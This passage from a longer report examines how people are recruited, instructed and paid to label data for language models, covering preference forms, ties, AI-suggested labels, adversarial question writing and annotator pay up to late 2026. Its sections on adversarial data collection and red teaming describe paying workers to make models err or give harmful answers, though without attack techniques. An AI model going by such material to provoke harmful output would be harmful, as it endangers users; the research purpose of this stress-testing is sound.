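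Even so, ratings and comparisons agreed on only 40.6% of pairs, not far above the 33% expected from two unrelated sets of judgments with the same mix of wins and ties. But people also disagree when they use the same form. One person's comparisons matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side chose "equal". Scored the same way, ratings matched comparisons 63% of the time. Much of the apparent contradiction between ratings and comparisons may therefore be ordinary disagreement between people.

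The choice of method had a clearer effect on tests of finished models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings by GPT-3.5 Turbo and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. When people compared Alpaca's answers with those of a reference model, randomly chosen answers won 33.9% of the time, those picked by the ratings model 39.2%, and those picked by the comparisons model 45.1%. When people rated answers instead, the two reward models produced nearly equal gains of 5.0 and 4.3 points. A developer who both trains and tests with comparisons could therefore overestimate the improvement users would notice when they see one answer at a time.

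### Ties, strength and left-right order

A requester who allows ties must decide what to do with them. Suppose 45 of 100 workers prefer answer A, 15 prefer B and 40 see no difference.

| Treatment of the 40 workers | Share for A | Bradley-Terry lead |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 75% | 1.1 |
| Count each as half a vote for A and half for B | 65% | 0.6 |
| Force a choice, and they flip a coin | 65% on average | 0.6 |
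| Force a choice, and they all pick A because it is longer | 85% | 1.7 |

Dropping ties, as Bansal and colleagues did before training, exaggerates the lead of the preferred option. Forcing a choice does no harm on average if undecided workers choose at random, but if they decide by a trivial difference in length, the results can show a strong preference. Counting ties as half-votes avoids both problems, as long as workers don't choose "equal" to get out of reading.

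How often people choose a tie probably depends on the instructions as well as the answers. In the comparisons by Bansal and colleagues, people chose "equal" 31% of the time. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), annotators comparing human and AI tutors were told to choose "Both are Equal" only when absolutely necessary. The first seven annotators listed did so in 11 of 840 judgments (1.3%).

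Some forms also ask how much better the preferred answer is. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people on Prolific chose between chatbot answers that did or did not use their personal information, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first said "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had said "slightly better". A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so 59% indicates more consistency than the same figure would on a form without ties.

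The gap between 74% and 59% could be due to chance with so few judgments, but it fits the idea that strong preferences are more stable. The researchers then trained and tested their reward model only on pairs with a strong preference, which left 291 of the 821 usable judgments and excluded close calls. People may also mean different things by "much", as the two vendors' workers in the NVIDIA data apparently did.

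The position of the answers can also affect which one workers choose. Suppose two models are equally good, but workers pick the left-hand answer in a tenth of comparisons regardless of its content. A model whose answers always appear on the left will then win 55% of comparisons. Randomising the order, as *LLMAdBench* and *Educators' Perceptions* did, brings the expected figure back to 50%. This turns the bias into random error, so the requester still needs more labels. The majority label for a pair can still be wrong if all the workers who judge that pair see it in the same order.

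Kern and colleagues note that decades of survey research have found that the order of options changes people's answers, which is one reason to randomise it. Order can also affect language models' answers. Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 Turbo each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed, and 47% of pairs ended in a tie.

### Which standard should workers apply?

A single overall question leaves workers to decide what matters. One annotator in *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* preferred the AI tutor in 12 of 30 pairs for conciseness but in 27 of 30 for scaffolding (guiding a student towards the answer). If the form had asked only which tutor was better, the result would have depended on how much this person valued conciseness, and someone who agreed with them on both qualities could still have chosen a different tutor.

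Separate criteria make such differences visible, but the requester then has to decide how to combine them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a compromise in which annotators first score each answer separately for factual grounding, safety and format, then compare the answers as a whole. The developer can treat safety as a minimum requirement and use the comparison for everything else. Scoring factual grounding first may lead annotators to give it more weight in the overall comparison, much as question order affected the hate speech labels.

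Instructions can set a standard for judging answers or leave it open. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators compared answers to programming questions on behalf of an imagined user, with instructions to ignore correctness and choose the answer that served that user better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked people which answer they would prefer to receive, without suggesting that more personal answers were better. This mattered because the study tested whether people wanted personal answers at all. With ordinary instructions to the chatbot, they preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the other in 41.9%.

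Annotators can interpret words such as "helpful" and "harmless" quite differently, according to research cited by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They also cite evidence that people who think they are training a system change their answers to teach it the behaviour they think it should have. "Which answer do you prefer?" and "Which answer should the chatbot give?" may therefore produce different data, so requesters should decide which question they want answered.

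### Breaking answers into claims

People comparing two long answers may choose badly because it is hard to keep both in mind. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a screen designed to make this easier. GPT-4 splits each answer into short claims. The screen fades claims that seem less relevant to the question and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. Workers can still read the original text.

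The researchers recruited 160 people on Prolific, who each judged five pairs with DxHF and five on an ordinary screen. Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% without it, and judgments with DxHF took 18 seconds longer on average. The accuracy gain rose to 6.4 points when the researchers excluded judgments that people said they were fully confident in.

"Accuracy" here meant agreement with existing preference labels from Anthropic's workers, who had chosen which answer was more helpful, so a person who disagreed with them for a good reason counted as wrong. The study used only ten pairs, after the researchers had removed those that needed specialist knowledge and those whose answers differed greatly in length. If errors were independent, a majority vote of three people using the ordinary screen would be about 67% accurate. One person using DxHF is nearly as accurate, so it may be worth the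 extra 18 seconds.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the model that picks out the important points could introduce bias, because workers may overlook a claim they would have cared about if the model fades it. They report that people's answers varied less with DxHF, perhaps because people read better or because the screen drew everyone's attention to the same points. They say DxHF suits factual comparisons better than judgments of tone or style. One participant warned that analysing separate claims can mislead people who don't also read the whole text.

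### Changing people to suit the algorithm

An algorithm that learns from people's choices has to assume something about how they choose. Researchers usually try to make this assumption more realistic, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit it. They taught people a game in which a vehicle gains and loses points as it crosses a grid, then asked them to compare pairs of short paths.

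One common assumption is that people prefer the path that earned more points. Another is that they prefer the path with better decisions, regardless of points. Buying a winning lottery ticket rates well under the first assumption but badly under the second, because it was a poor bet.

| Change | People per group | Did choices move towards the intended rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Show each path's score under the rule | 39 to 43 | Yes, for both rules |
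| Teach people to calculate the score | 10 | Yes, for both rules |
| Teach them in one game and test them in another | 10 | Only for the points rule |
| Reword the question | 9 | Reliably only for the points rule |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people towards the points rule. Asking which one reflected "better decision-making" had no reliable effect, perhaps because people already leaned towards the rule that wording was meant to encourage. In another version of the game, with chance events, one rewording reliably moved people's choices, but towards a different rule from the one the researchers intended.

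When people's choices fitted the assumption better, the algorithm usually learned the game's scoring better. People trained to calculate points were an exception. Their choices followed the points rule closely, but the algorithm learned less from them than from the choices of untrained people.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people expressed their goals without changing the goals. They could defend this claim in the game because they had taught everyone the same scoring. A chatbot developer doesn't know users' goals, so it would struggle to tell whether a new question had clarified people's preferences or replaced them. The researchers expect their methods to matter most when people judge a long series of actions, since the competing rules usually give the same result for a single answer.

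### Showing workers a model's label

A suggested answer is the strongest hint a form can give. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect of such suggestions on 410 people from Prolific. In the main experiment, people labelled 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, choosing which of 20 themes applied. Some saw no suggestions, some saw themes suggested by GPT-4 next to the quote, and some saw those themes already highlighted among the possible answers. Five people labelled each quote in each version.

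GPT-4's suggested themes didn't save workers time. Those who saw the suggestions, and also had to rate them, averaged 66 to 79 seconds a quote, compared with 54 seconds for those who didn't see them. But the suggestions had a large effect on the labels. A majority of workers chose 40% of GPT-4's themes without seeing suggestions, compared with between 81% and 87% when the themes were suggested. Saying that the suggestions came from AI didn't noticeably change how helpful people found them.

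Showing people GPT-4's suggestions also made the model look better. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against labels from unassisted workers and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Unassisted workers found the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data in four quotes, while those given written suggestions found it in 19. A health department could have drawn different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

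GPT-4 may have noticed themes that people missed, so some of the changes may have been corrections. Schroeder and colleagues found that people failed simple comprehension checks equally often with and without suggestions, which gives no sign that they had stopped understanding the task. But a second group saw suggestions from another model, Llama, and their labels moved towards Llama's by about as much, also reaching 0.79. The two models' own labels matched each other at only 0.62, so the suggestions probably did more than help people see the right answer.

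### When a form steers the answer

A design clearly reduces error if it brings labels closer to a standard that the design didn't influence. Sigurdsson and colleagues had such a standard for recall, because they already knew some of the activities in each video. For subjective labels, a requester could repeat the two-model comparison deliberately, by showing conflicting suggestions to randomly assigned groups of workers. If the groups' labels diverge, the workers are following the suggestions. A requester can test wording the same way, by giving one group a question that mentions accuracy, another a question that mentions friendliness and a third a question that mentions neither.

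If the labels barely change between forms of the question, the requester can use the cheapest one. If they change a lot, there may be no neutral form. Even with a plain pair of answers, the people without settled opinions whom Ghafouri and colleagues describe can pick up cues such as length and position. The requester then has to decide which question to ask, such as which answer a patient could follow most easily, and describe the resulting data as answers to that question.

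## Paying people to find a model's mistakes

In adversarial data collection, a requester pays people to write inputs on which a model makes a mistake. A worker might write a question about a passage and earn extra if the model answers it wrongly. Because workers create the material instead of labelling what someone else has chosen, the payment rule affects what the dataset contains as well as how accurate it is. The requester can see immediately that the model and the worker disagree, but needs other people to check which is right.

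### From a written sentence to a bonus

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid Mechanical Turk workers to find a model's mistakes over three rounds. Each worker read a passage and received a target label of "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or "neither". The worker then had to write a sentence that fit the label but that the model would label differently. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, which is definitely correct, but the model chose "neither".

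After each attempt, the worker saw the probability the model assigned to each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in the others. If it was wrong, the worker explained why the model might have failed, and two other workers checked the sentence. If they disagreed, a third decided. Writers earned a standard rate plus a bonus for each mistake that the checkers confirmed. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and raised the pay.

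| Round | Model disagreed with the writer | Checkers sided with the writer | Average attempts per passage | Average seconds per confirmed mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 |

In the second and third rounds, about half of the apparent successes failed the check. A requester who paid bonuses without checking would have spent about half the bonus money on sentences whose labels other people disputed. Finding mistakes looks slightly easier in the third round than in the second because the third added passages from news, fiction and other sources. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate of confirmed mistakes fell to 6.9%.

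Such rates are hard to compare between projects. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a website for running the same loop on several tasks. The paper gives a confirmed rate of 33% for a collection made up almost entirely of sentences from these three rounds, so the two teams must have counted differently.

### What each payment rule encourages

| Payment | What it tempts workers to do |
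|---|---|
| Flat rate per attempt | Write easy inputs quickly |
| Fixed sum for a set of successes | Write ambiguous items, and stop once the set is complete |
| Bonus for each confirmed mistake | Repeat a trick that has already worked |
| Hourly pay | Work slowly, with no extra reward for a hard-won success |
| Points or prizes | Chase the score, or give up if the leaders are far ahead |

A worker who discovers that a model can't subtract dates can collect a bonus on every passage that contains two dates, but the requester learns little from the fiftieth example. Nie and colleagues retrained the model after each round, which makes old tricks less profitable. From the second round on, they also picked a model at random from a group for each attempt, so that workers couldn't exploit a weakness that only one model had. In samples from each round, the share of sentences that depended on numbers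 fell from 38% in the first to less than 20% in the third, though the new passages also contained fewer numbers. A requester could also pay more for a new kind of mistake than for a repeat, but someone would have to decide what counts as new.

Nie and colleagues' workers moved on from a passage once the model got one sentence wrong, so they had no reason to look for a second weakness there. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues instead asked workers for ten sentences about each passage and paid a bonus for every confirmed mistake. They report that writing several sentences helped workers understand the model and led to harder examples.

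In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) accepted only questions that the model answered wrongly. A Mechanical Turk worker earned $2 for writing up to five such questions about a Wikipedia passage. Workers highlighted the right answer in the passage, and the model's answer counted as wrong if it shared too few words with theirs. The researchers used three models in turn.

| Model | Successful attempts | Average time per task | Implied hourly pay |
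|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 9 min 12 s | $13.05 |
| BERT | 47.1% | 12 min 2 s | $9.97 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 11 min 26 s | $10.49 |

The payment stayed at $2, so workers earned less per hour against the two stronger models. All three models are now obsolete, and current ones would make far fewer mistakes on such simple questions.

Requesters can reward people with points, which cost almost nothing. Kiela and colleagues ranked users on a leaderboard and planned to add badges, hoping that language enthusiasts would enjoy making models fail. Such rewards suit people who like the challenge, but they won't attract someone who needs the income.

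### Why a fixed bonus stops working

Suppose a requester pays 20 cents for every question and a $1 bonus for each confirmed mistake. An easy question takes one minute to write and never fools the model, so a worker who writes only easy questions earns $12 an hour. A serious attempt to fool the model takes two minutes, so a worker can make 30 attempts an hour and earn $6 plus any bonuses.

| Attempts that succeed | Hourly pay for serious attempts | Hourly pay for easy questions | Bonus needed to match |
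|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $18.00 | $12.00 | $0.50 |
| 20% | $12.00 | $12.00 | $1.00 |
| 10% | $9.00 | $12.00 | $2.00 |
| 5% | $7.50 | $12.00 | $4.00 |
| 2% | $6.60 | $12.00 | $10.00 |

Each serious attempt takes an extra minute, in which the worker could have earned 20 cents. If a share s of these attempts succeed and each success earns a bonus b, trying is worthwhile only when sb is more than 20 cents. A $1 bonus therefore works only while the model fails on more than a fifth of serious attempts. If the failure rate drops below that, workers who care only about money will write easy questions, and the requester may mistake their lack of effort for an improvement in the model.

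The requester can keep raising the bonus, but a confirmed mistake that cost $1 in total when 40% of attempts succeeded will cost $20 when only 2% do. Workers' earnings also depend more on luck. At a 2% success rate, a worker who makes 30 attempts in an hour has a 55% chance of earning no bonus for that hour, and people who dislike risk will want still more money. Hourly pay removes the risk, but the requester then needs another way to tell workers who tried and failed from those who were idle, such as reading the failed attempts.

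Kiela and colleagues put the cost of creating and checking each example in Nie and colleagues' dataset at about $1, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 per example for two similar datasets that people wrote without a model. They expected the cost to rise as models improved.

### Ambiguous questions

A worker can also get credit for beating the model when the model hasn't made a mistake. If a question has two defensible answers and the model picks the one the worker didn't highlight, the computer records a success. The same happens if the worker highlights a wrong answer and the model gives the right one. Bonuses for disagreement therefore reward unclear questions and bad labels unless other people check the questions and answers.

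Some projects checked items more strictly than others. Wallace and colleagues kept a sentence if three people who couldn't see the writer's label all gave it the same label, or if four out of five did. Bartolo and colleagues kept a test question if at least one of three people gave the same answer as the writer. The table shows how often an item would pass each check if the checkers judged independently.

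| Rule | Ambiguous item (each checker agrees with the writer 50% of the time) | Hard but fair item (75%) | Clear item (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three agrees (Bartolo and colleagues) | 88% | 98% | 99.9% |
| Two agree, or two of three (Nie and colleagues) | 50% | 84% | 97% |
| Three agree, or four of five (Wallace and colleagues) | 22% | 66% | 93% |

The strictest rule stops most ambiguous items, but it also denies the bonus on a third of the hard, fair items that the requester most wants. The most lenient rule stops hardly any ambiguous items. Bartolo and colleagues used the lenient rule mainly to make their three datasets comparable, and relied on screening and reviews to keep out bad writers. They read a sample of each worker's tasks, 11 for someone who had done 100, and discarded everything by anyone whose success rate fell below 80%.

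Even under the lenient rule, the share of test questions that passed fell from 88% for the weakest model to 83% for the strongest. As the model improves, a larger share of the questions it still gets wrong may also be unfair to people.

In *Fool Me Twice*, Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues (2021) tried to remove the reward for ambiguity by changing the scoring. In their game, which Google employees played, an author wrote a true or false claim from a Wikipedia page. Another player saw two claims and had to pick the false one. This player started with 120 points and lost points over time and for each hint. The author received the lost points if the player chose correctly, and neither scored if the player chose wrongly.

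An author therefore does best with a claim that is difficult but possible to work out. If nine in ten players solve such a claim with 40 points left, the author receives 80 points from each of them, an average of 72 across all players. If an ambiguous claim makes players use up 100 points and then guess, the author averages only 50. That is still more than the 20 points the author receives for an easy claim that everybody solves with 100 points left.

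Players chose wrongly in 20% of votes. In a sample of 50 claims that both people and models had misjudged, only two had the wrong label and two more lacked necessary evidence. The wording of the claims also revealed less about their labels than in FEVER, an earlier crowdsourced dataset. A program given the claims without any evidence classified 62% of them correctly, compared with 79% for FEVER.

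The scoring rule may not explain these results, because no comparison group wrote claims under a different rule. The players were also not ordinary crowd workers, and the game showed claim writers which words would help a search program find the evidence. Some players received money, but Eisenschlos and colleagues did not tie it to speed or accuracy because they worried that doing so would distort players' motivation.

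### Does the data train better models?

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers either to write questions that a model would answer incorrectly or to write questions without a model. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions about a passage. Workers in the first group earned another 15 cents for each question the model got wrong, so they could double their pay. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

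The researchers then built three training sets of equal size from the same passages. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions by the same writers, including those that hadn't fooled BERT. The third contained questions by people who had no model to fool. The table shows how often a RoBERTa model trained on each set gave exactly the right answer on four tests.

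| Test | Only questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same writers | Questions written without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat the AI* questions written against RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP (also written against a model) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD (ordinary questions) | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA (ordinary questions) | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |

Training on adversarial data improved results on adversarial tests but usually worsened them on ordinary ones. Questions that fooled the model were also generally worse training data than a random selection of questions written by the same people. A requester who pays for every attempt but keeps only the successful ones may be discarding the better data.

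One reason may be that questions that fool the model are more likely to have wrong labels. Kaushik and colleagues checked only about a fifth of the questions, though they discarded all of a worker's questions if at least 20% of those checked were invalid. The bonus also changed what people asked about. In sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of those written without a model began with "when", compared with 103 in a random sample of those written to fool the model and 50 of those that did fool it. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers had learned to avoid them.

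Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers an existing question to edit. Kiela and colleagues report that this worked in a project on review sentiment, where people who edited a real sentence produced more varied language than people who wrote one from scratch.

Wallace and colleagues thought a single round might be too short to show the benefits, so they ran 20 rounds on Mechanical Turk, collecting 550 sentences per round with each of three methods. Workers faced no model, a model that never changed, or a model that the researchers retrained after every round. All of them wrote about the same ten passages.

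For the first four rounds, ordinary sentences, written without a model, produced the best training data. By the end, sentences written to fool the retrained model were better. A model trained on them got 84.4% of an expert-written test right, making 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary sentences, while people got 93.2% right. The sentences written to fool the model cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues consider them worth the price because adding more ordinary sentences had almost stopped helping.

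However, the reduction in errors shrank to 16% when the researchers trained a different kind of model on the same data. The gain was also largely confined to the ten passages used in the twenty rounds. On standard tests with other passages, all three methods gave similar results.

### Suggesting questions to the writers

If successes are rare, the requester can make them quicker to find instead of raising the bonus. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) gave some Mechanical Turk workers an assistant that suggested questions, which they could use, edit or ignore. The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of 20 versions of the job and collected 2,000 checked questions for each version. Base pay was equal, and workers who had a model to beat earned a bonus for each confirmed success.

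The table shows five versions. The last two columns give the scores, out of 100, of a model trained on the questions. "Hard suggestions" are those on which the model to beat did worst.

| Version | Questions that fooled the model | Minutes per success | *Beat the AI* questions written against BERT | Broad set of other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus, no assistant | 0.6% | 192 | 28.3 | 52.0 |
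| Bonus, no assistant | 1.9% | 81 | 34.2 | 58.8 |
| No bonus, hard suggestions | 4.0% | 29 | 26.1 | 54.3 |
| Bonus, hard suggestions with answers | 9.5% | 11 | 36.2 | 55.2 |
| Bonus, most likely suggestions with answers | 5.6% | 16 | 40.3 | 55.9 |

Without an assistant, a worker needed 81 minutes per success, so a 15-cent bonus like the one in Kaushik and colleagues' study would have added only 11 cents an hour. With hard suggestions and answers, the same bonus would have added 81 cents an hour. Suggestions alone produced more successes than the bonus alone. But workers with a bonus could also see the model's answers and had different instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the money. It also didn't compare bonuses of different sizes.

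Fooling the model more often did not reliably produce better data. The version with the highest success rate produced a weaker model on both tests than the version with the next-highest rate. On the broad set, none of the versions with an assistant matched the score of people who had a bonus and no assistant. A requester who compares versions by how often writers fool the model could easily choose the wrong one.

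These results also seem to contradict Kaushik and colleagues, since adversarial questions beat ordinary ones on a broad set of tests (58.8 compared with 52.0). The difference may be that other workers checked every question here. Also, 98% of the adversarial questions had failed to fool the model, and Kaushik and colleagues found such failed attempts more useful. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that adversarial data helps most when there is little of it, but Wallace and colleagues found the opposite on their task. For now, the safest choice is probably to mix adversarial and ordinary data, as Kiela and colleagues recommend.

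### When the mistake is a harmful answer

Developers also pay people to try to provoke their models into giving harmful answers, which they call red teaming. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 38,961 such attempts on models built by Anthropic. Among the models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless, larger ones were harder to provoke, while three other types of model showed no such trend. A fixed bonus for each success would therefore have paid people less for testing the larger models trained this way, whose remaining faults the company most needed to find.

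Success is also harder to define than in a reading test. The harmful answers ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical advice. If workers get a bonus only when reviewers agree that an answer is harmful, they will earn more by seeking blatantly harmful answers, because reviewers will agree about those more often. Paying workers for the time they spend on an assigned subject would avoid this, as long as someone reads the work.

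When a model's mistakes involve disturbing material, the workers who find them have to read it, and so do the people who check their work. A bonus for each mistake pays workers to see more of this material and puts the most pressure on those who most need the money. Hourly pay lets workers stop or change subject without losing a bonus. For the hate speech project on Dynabench, the organisers hired analysts instead of using crowd workers, and gave the analysts training, support and feedback throughout.

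When a small team or a few members of a crowd do most of the work, the model may learn to recognise those people's habits instead of the fault they were looking for. Nie and colleagues tested for this by reserving some workers' sentences for the test set. Models trained on the other workers' sentences scored three to five percentage points lower on the reserved sentences than on the whole test set. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible, but models trained on none of the new data scored about the same on both, so the gap probably comes from the writers' habits. A requester can reduce it by limiting how many items each person contributes, but this means turning away the people who are best at finding mistakes.

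## Pay and task design in preference labelling for language models

AI developers who describe how they collected preference comparisons usually say a lot about screening and instructions but little about pay. The classic experiments on pay mostly used short tasks on Mechanical Turk. Whether their findings apply to comparing chatbot answers depends on how developers organise that work and what workers could lose by being careless.

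### OpenAI's labellers, 2019 to 2022

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI bought labels through the vendor Scale AI. Workers read a text and picked the best of several summaries, and Scale mixed in benchmark items to estimate how reliable each worker was. On one set of summaries, workers agreed with the researchers only 38% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with later ones for choices between two options, because these workers had several to choose from. An earlier form asked for ratings from one to ten, but the researchers found it hard to judge a worker's performance from these.

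OpenAI managed its next group of workers much more closely. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers first compared summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few hired workers and wrote instructions. They then recruited more people through Upwork and two vendors, and paid them by the hour rather than per comparison. New workers received paid training, with immediate feedback on some items, and stayed only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

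Before reading the original post and comparing two summaries, workers wrote down what they thought each summary meant. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. Between 10% and 20% of each worker's items came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show workers where they differed. Workers could also discuss hard cases in a chat room, at office hours or on a video call. The researchers dismissed the lowest performers.

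On one set of comparisons, workers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The reward model was no better when the researchers removed workers with poor agreement from the finished data, and it got worse when they removed labels that workers had been unsure about. A majority vote of three workers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually bought one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs.

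*WebGPT* (2021), a project on answering questions with a web browser, also paid workers by the hour. Ten people from Upwork and 46 from the vendor Surge AI supplied the data, but the five most active produced about half of it.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired labellers through Upwork and Scale AI. It tested whether applicants flagged the same sensitive texts as the researchers, ranked answers the same way and wrote good replies to delicate requests. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on flagging and ranking, but this was a soft cut-off. Applicants also said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

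The screening had no obvious effect on how often workers agreed with each other. Workers who had passed the test agreed 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% in a separate group that hadn't taken it. OpenAI also changed its instructions during the project. It told workers to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so even someone who had learned the first rule perfectly would have made mistakes by applying it in the evaluation.

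Seventeen of the 19 workers who answered a voluntary survey agreed that the pay was fair. OpenAI did not publish the pay rate with the survey.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic relied more on workers' own intuitions. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had workers chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. They began with American Mechanical Turk workers who held the Masters qualification, about 20 of whom produced about 80% of the data. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, so they assessed these workers on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They didn't filter workers by which replies they chose, and later found that workers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time.

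Bai and colleagues at Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers a set amount per task, but could easily pay people on Upwork by the hour. They found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on platforms such as Upwork, though Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and supplied about 80% of the data. When the Mechanical Turk workers pointed out that a slower model made their tasks take longer, the researchers raised the rate. The difference between the platforms fits the argument that pay per item rewards rushing, but the platforms may also have attracted different people.

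Meta collected far more comparisons. For *Llama 2* (2023), it gathered more than a million in 14 weekly batches, from workers who had passed four selection tests. As the models improved, workers rated a rapidly growing share of the pairs as nearly equal. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, with new comparisons in each. Workers graded the strength of their preference on four levels and could then improve the better answer by editing it. Meta also reviewed the quality of the data and gave workers feedback. Neither paper reports how much the workers were paid.

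### Disclosures since late 2024

*HREF* (2024), an academic project on evaluating language models, is unusual in reporting both what it paid annotators and the score they needed to qualify. The researchers paid $16 an hour on Prolific and accepted only native English speakers with a degree and an approval rating above 99%. They tested 50 of these people on ten pairs of responses in which one was obviously better, and hired 16, each of whom had got at least nine right. On the real pairs, the annotators still agreed with each other only 67% of the time.

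| Project | Pay | Agreement | Between whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Hourly, rate not given | 73% | Workers and researchers |
| *WebGPT* | Hourly, rate not given | 74% | Workers and researchers |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Not given | 73% | Workers |
| Bai and colleagues | Per task or hourly | About 63% | Workers and researchers |
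| *HREF* | $16 an hour | 67% | Workers |

The table can't show which kind of pay works best, because the projects used different questions and counted ties differently.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared two task designs. In one, people chose the better answer. In the other, they also had guidelines and notes on each pair, such as how objective the question was and what qualities a good answer needed. The plain comparisons improved the reward model by 0.4 points, and the guided ones by 1.1. The guidelines also covered searching the web and using language models, so better tools may explain some of the gain.

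Preference collection for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, began in September 2024. Some of the workers came from KODA.AI, a contractor selected through competitive bidding. They had to pass a qualification task and then a calibration phase, and only those who agreed with expert labels often enough went on to the real work. They ranked and rated single answers, and held live conversations of four to ten turns in which they chose how the model should continue.

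Missing pay data is an old problem. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) examined 45 papers that applied machine learning and collected their own human labels, and 31 gave no information about compensation. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a standard set of questions for dataset builders, covering how they chose workers, which platform they used and why. To compare pay with label quality across developers, an outsider would also need hourly rates, the number of workers dismissed, and how often labellers agreed on the same set of pairs. None of the developers above published all of this.

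### The market in late 2026

Developers now recruit lawyers, doctors and engineers to judge answers that general workers can't. Instead of choosing between two answers, an expert may write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading answers to a particular question. For a question about an unpaid invoice, a lawyer might write that a good answer gives the deadline for suing and warns that it varies between states. A model can then use the rubric to grade thousands of answers, so a careless criterion can do far more damage than a careless comparison.

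*AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists advertised hourly rates of $400 for attorneys, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. It also reports that experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs, the job board that publishes *The AI Training Rate Card*, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. The table shows the highest and lowest median rates that platforms advertised for some kinds of work.

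| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 |
| Law | $141 | $20 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 |

Platforms hire in different countries, which explains part of these gaps. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the pay of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work.

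Advertised hourly rates are also a poor guide to workers' income. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), the data company Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each, which someone on $90 an hour would earn in about an hour and a half. Many contractors must therefore work short days or earn far less than the advertised rates.

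Poorly paid microtasks still existed alongside better-paid expert work in late 2025. In Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP story, a Venezuelan living in Colombia described working for five platforms for five to 25 cents a task. Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, was offering experts $30 to $50 an hour.

High rates for experts mainly affect who takes the job. An offer of $300 an hour attracts lawyers who would ignore $24, and they can spot errors that other people would miss. Doubling the pay of a lawyer who already has the job wouldn't necessarily improve the rubrics. Expertise can also cause mistakes. Díaz and colleagues cite research in which medical experts were more likely than other people to report that a text stated a medical fact when it didn't, because they already knew the fact was true.

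### What workers say about conditions

The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on 15 interviews and a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. The union and its partner, the advocacy group TechEquity, campaign for better conditions. The figures are self-reported and cover many kinds of data work.

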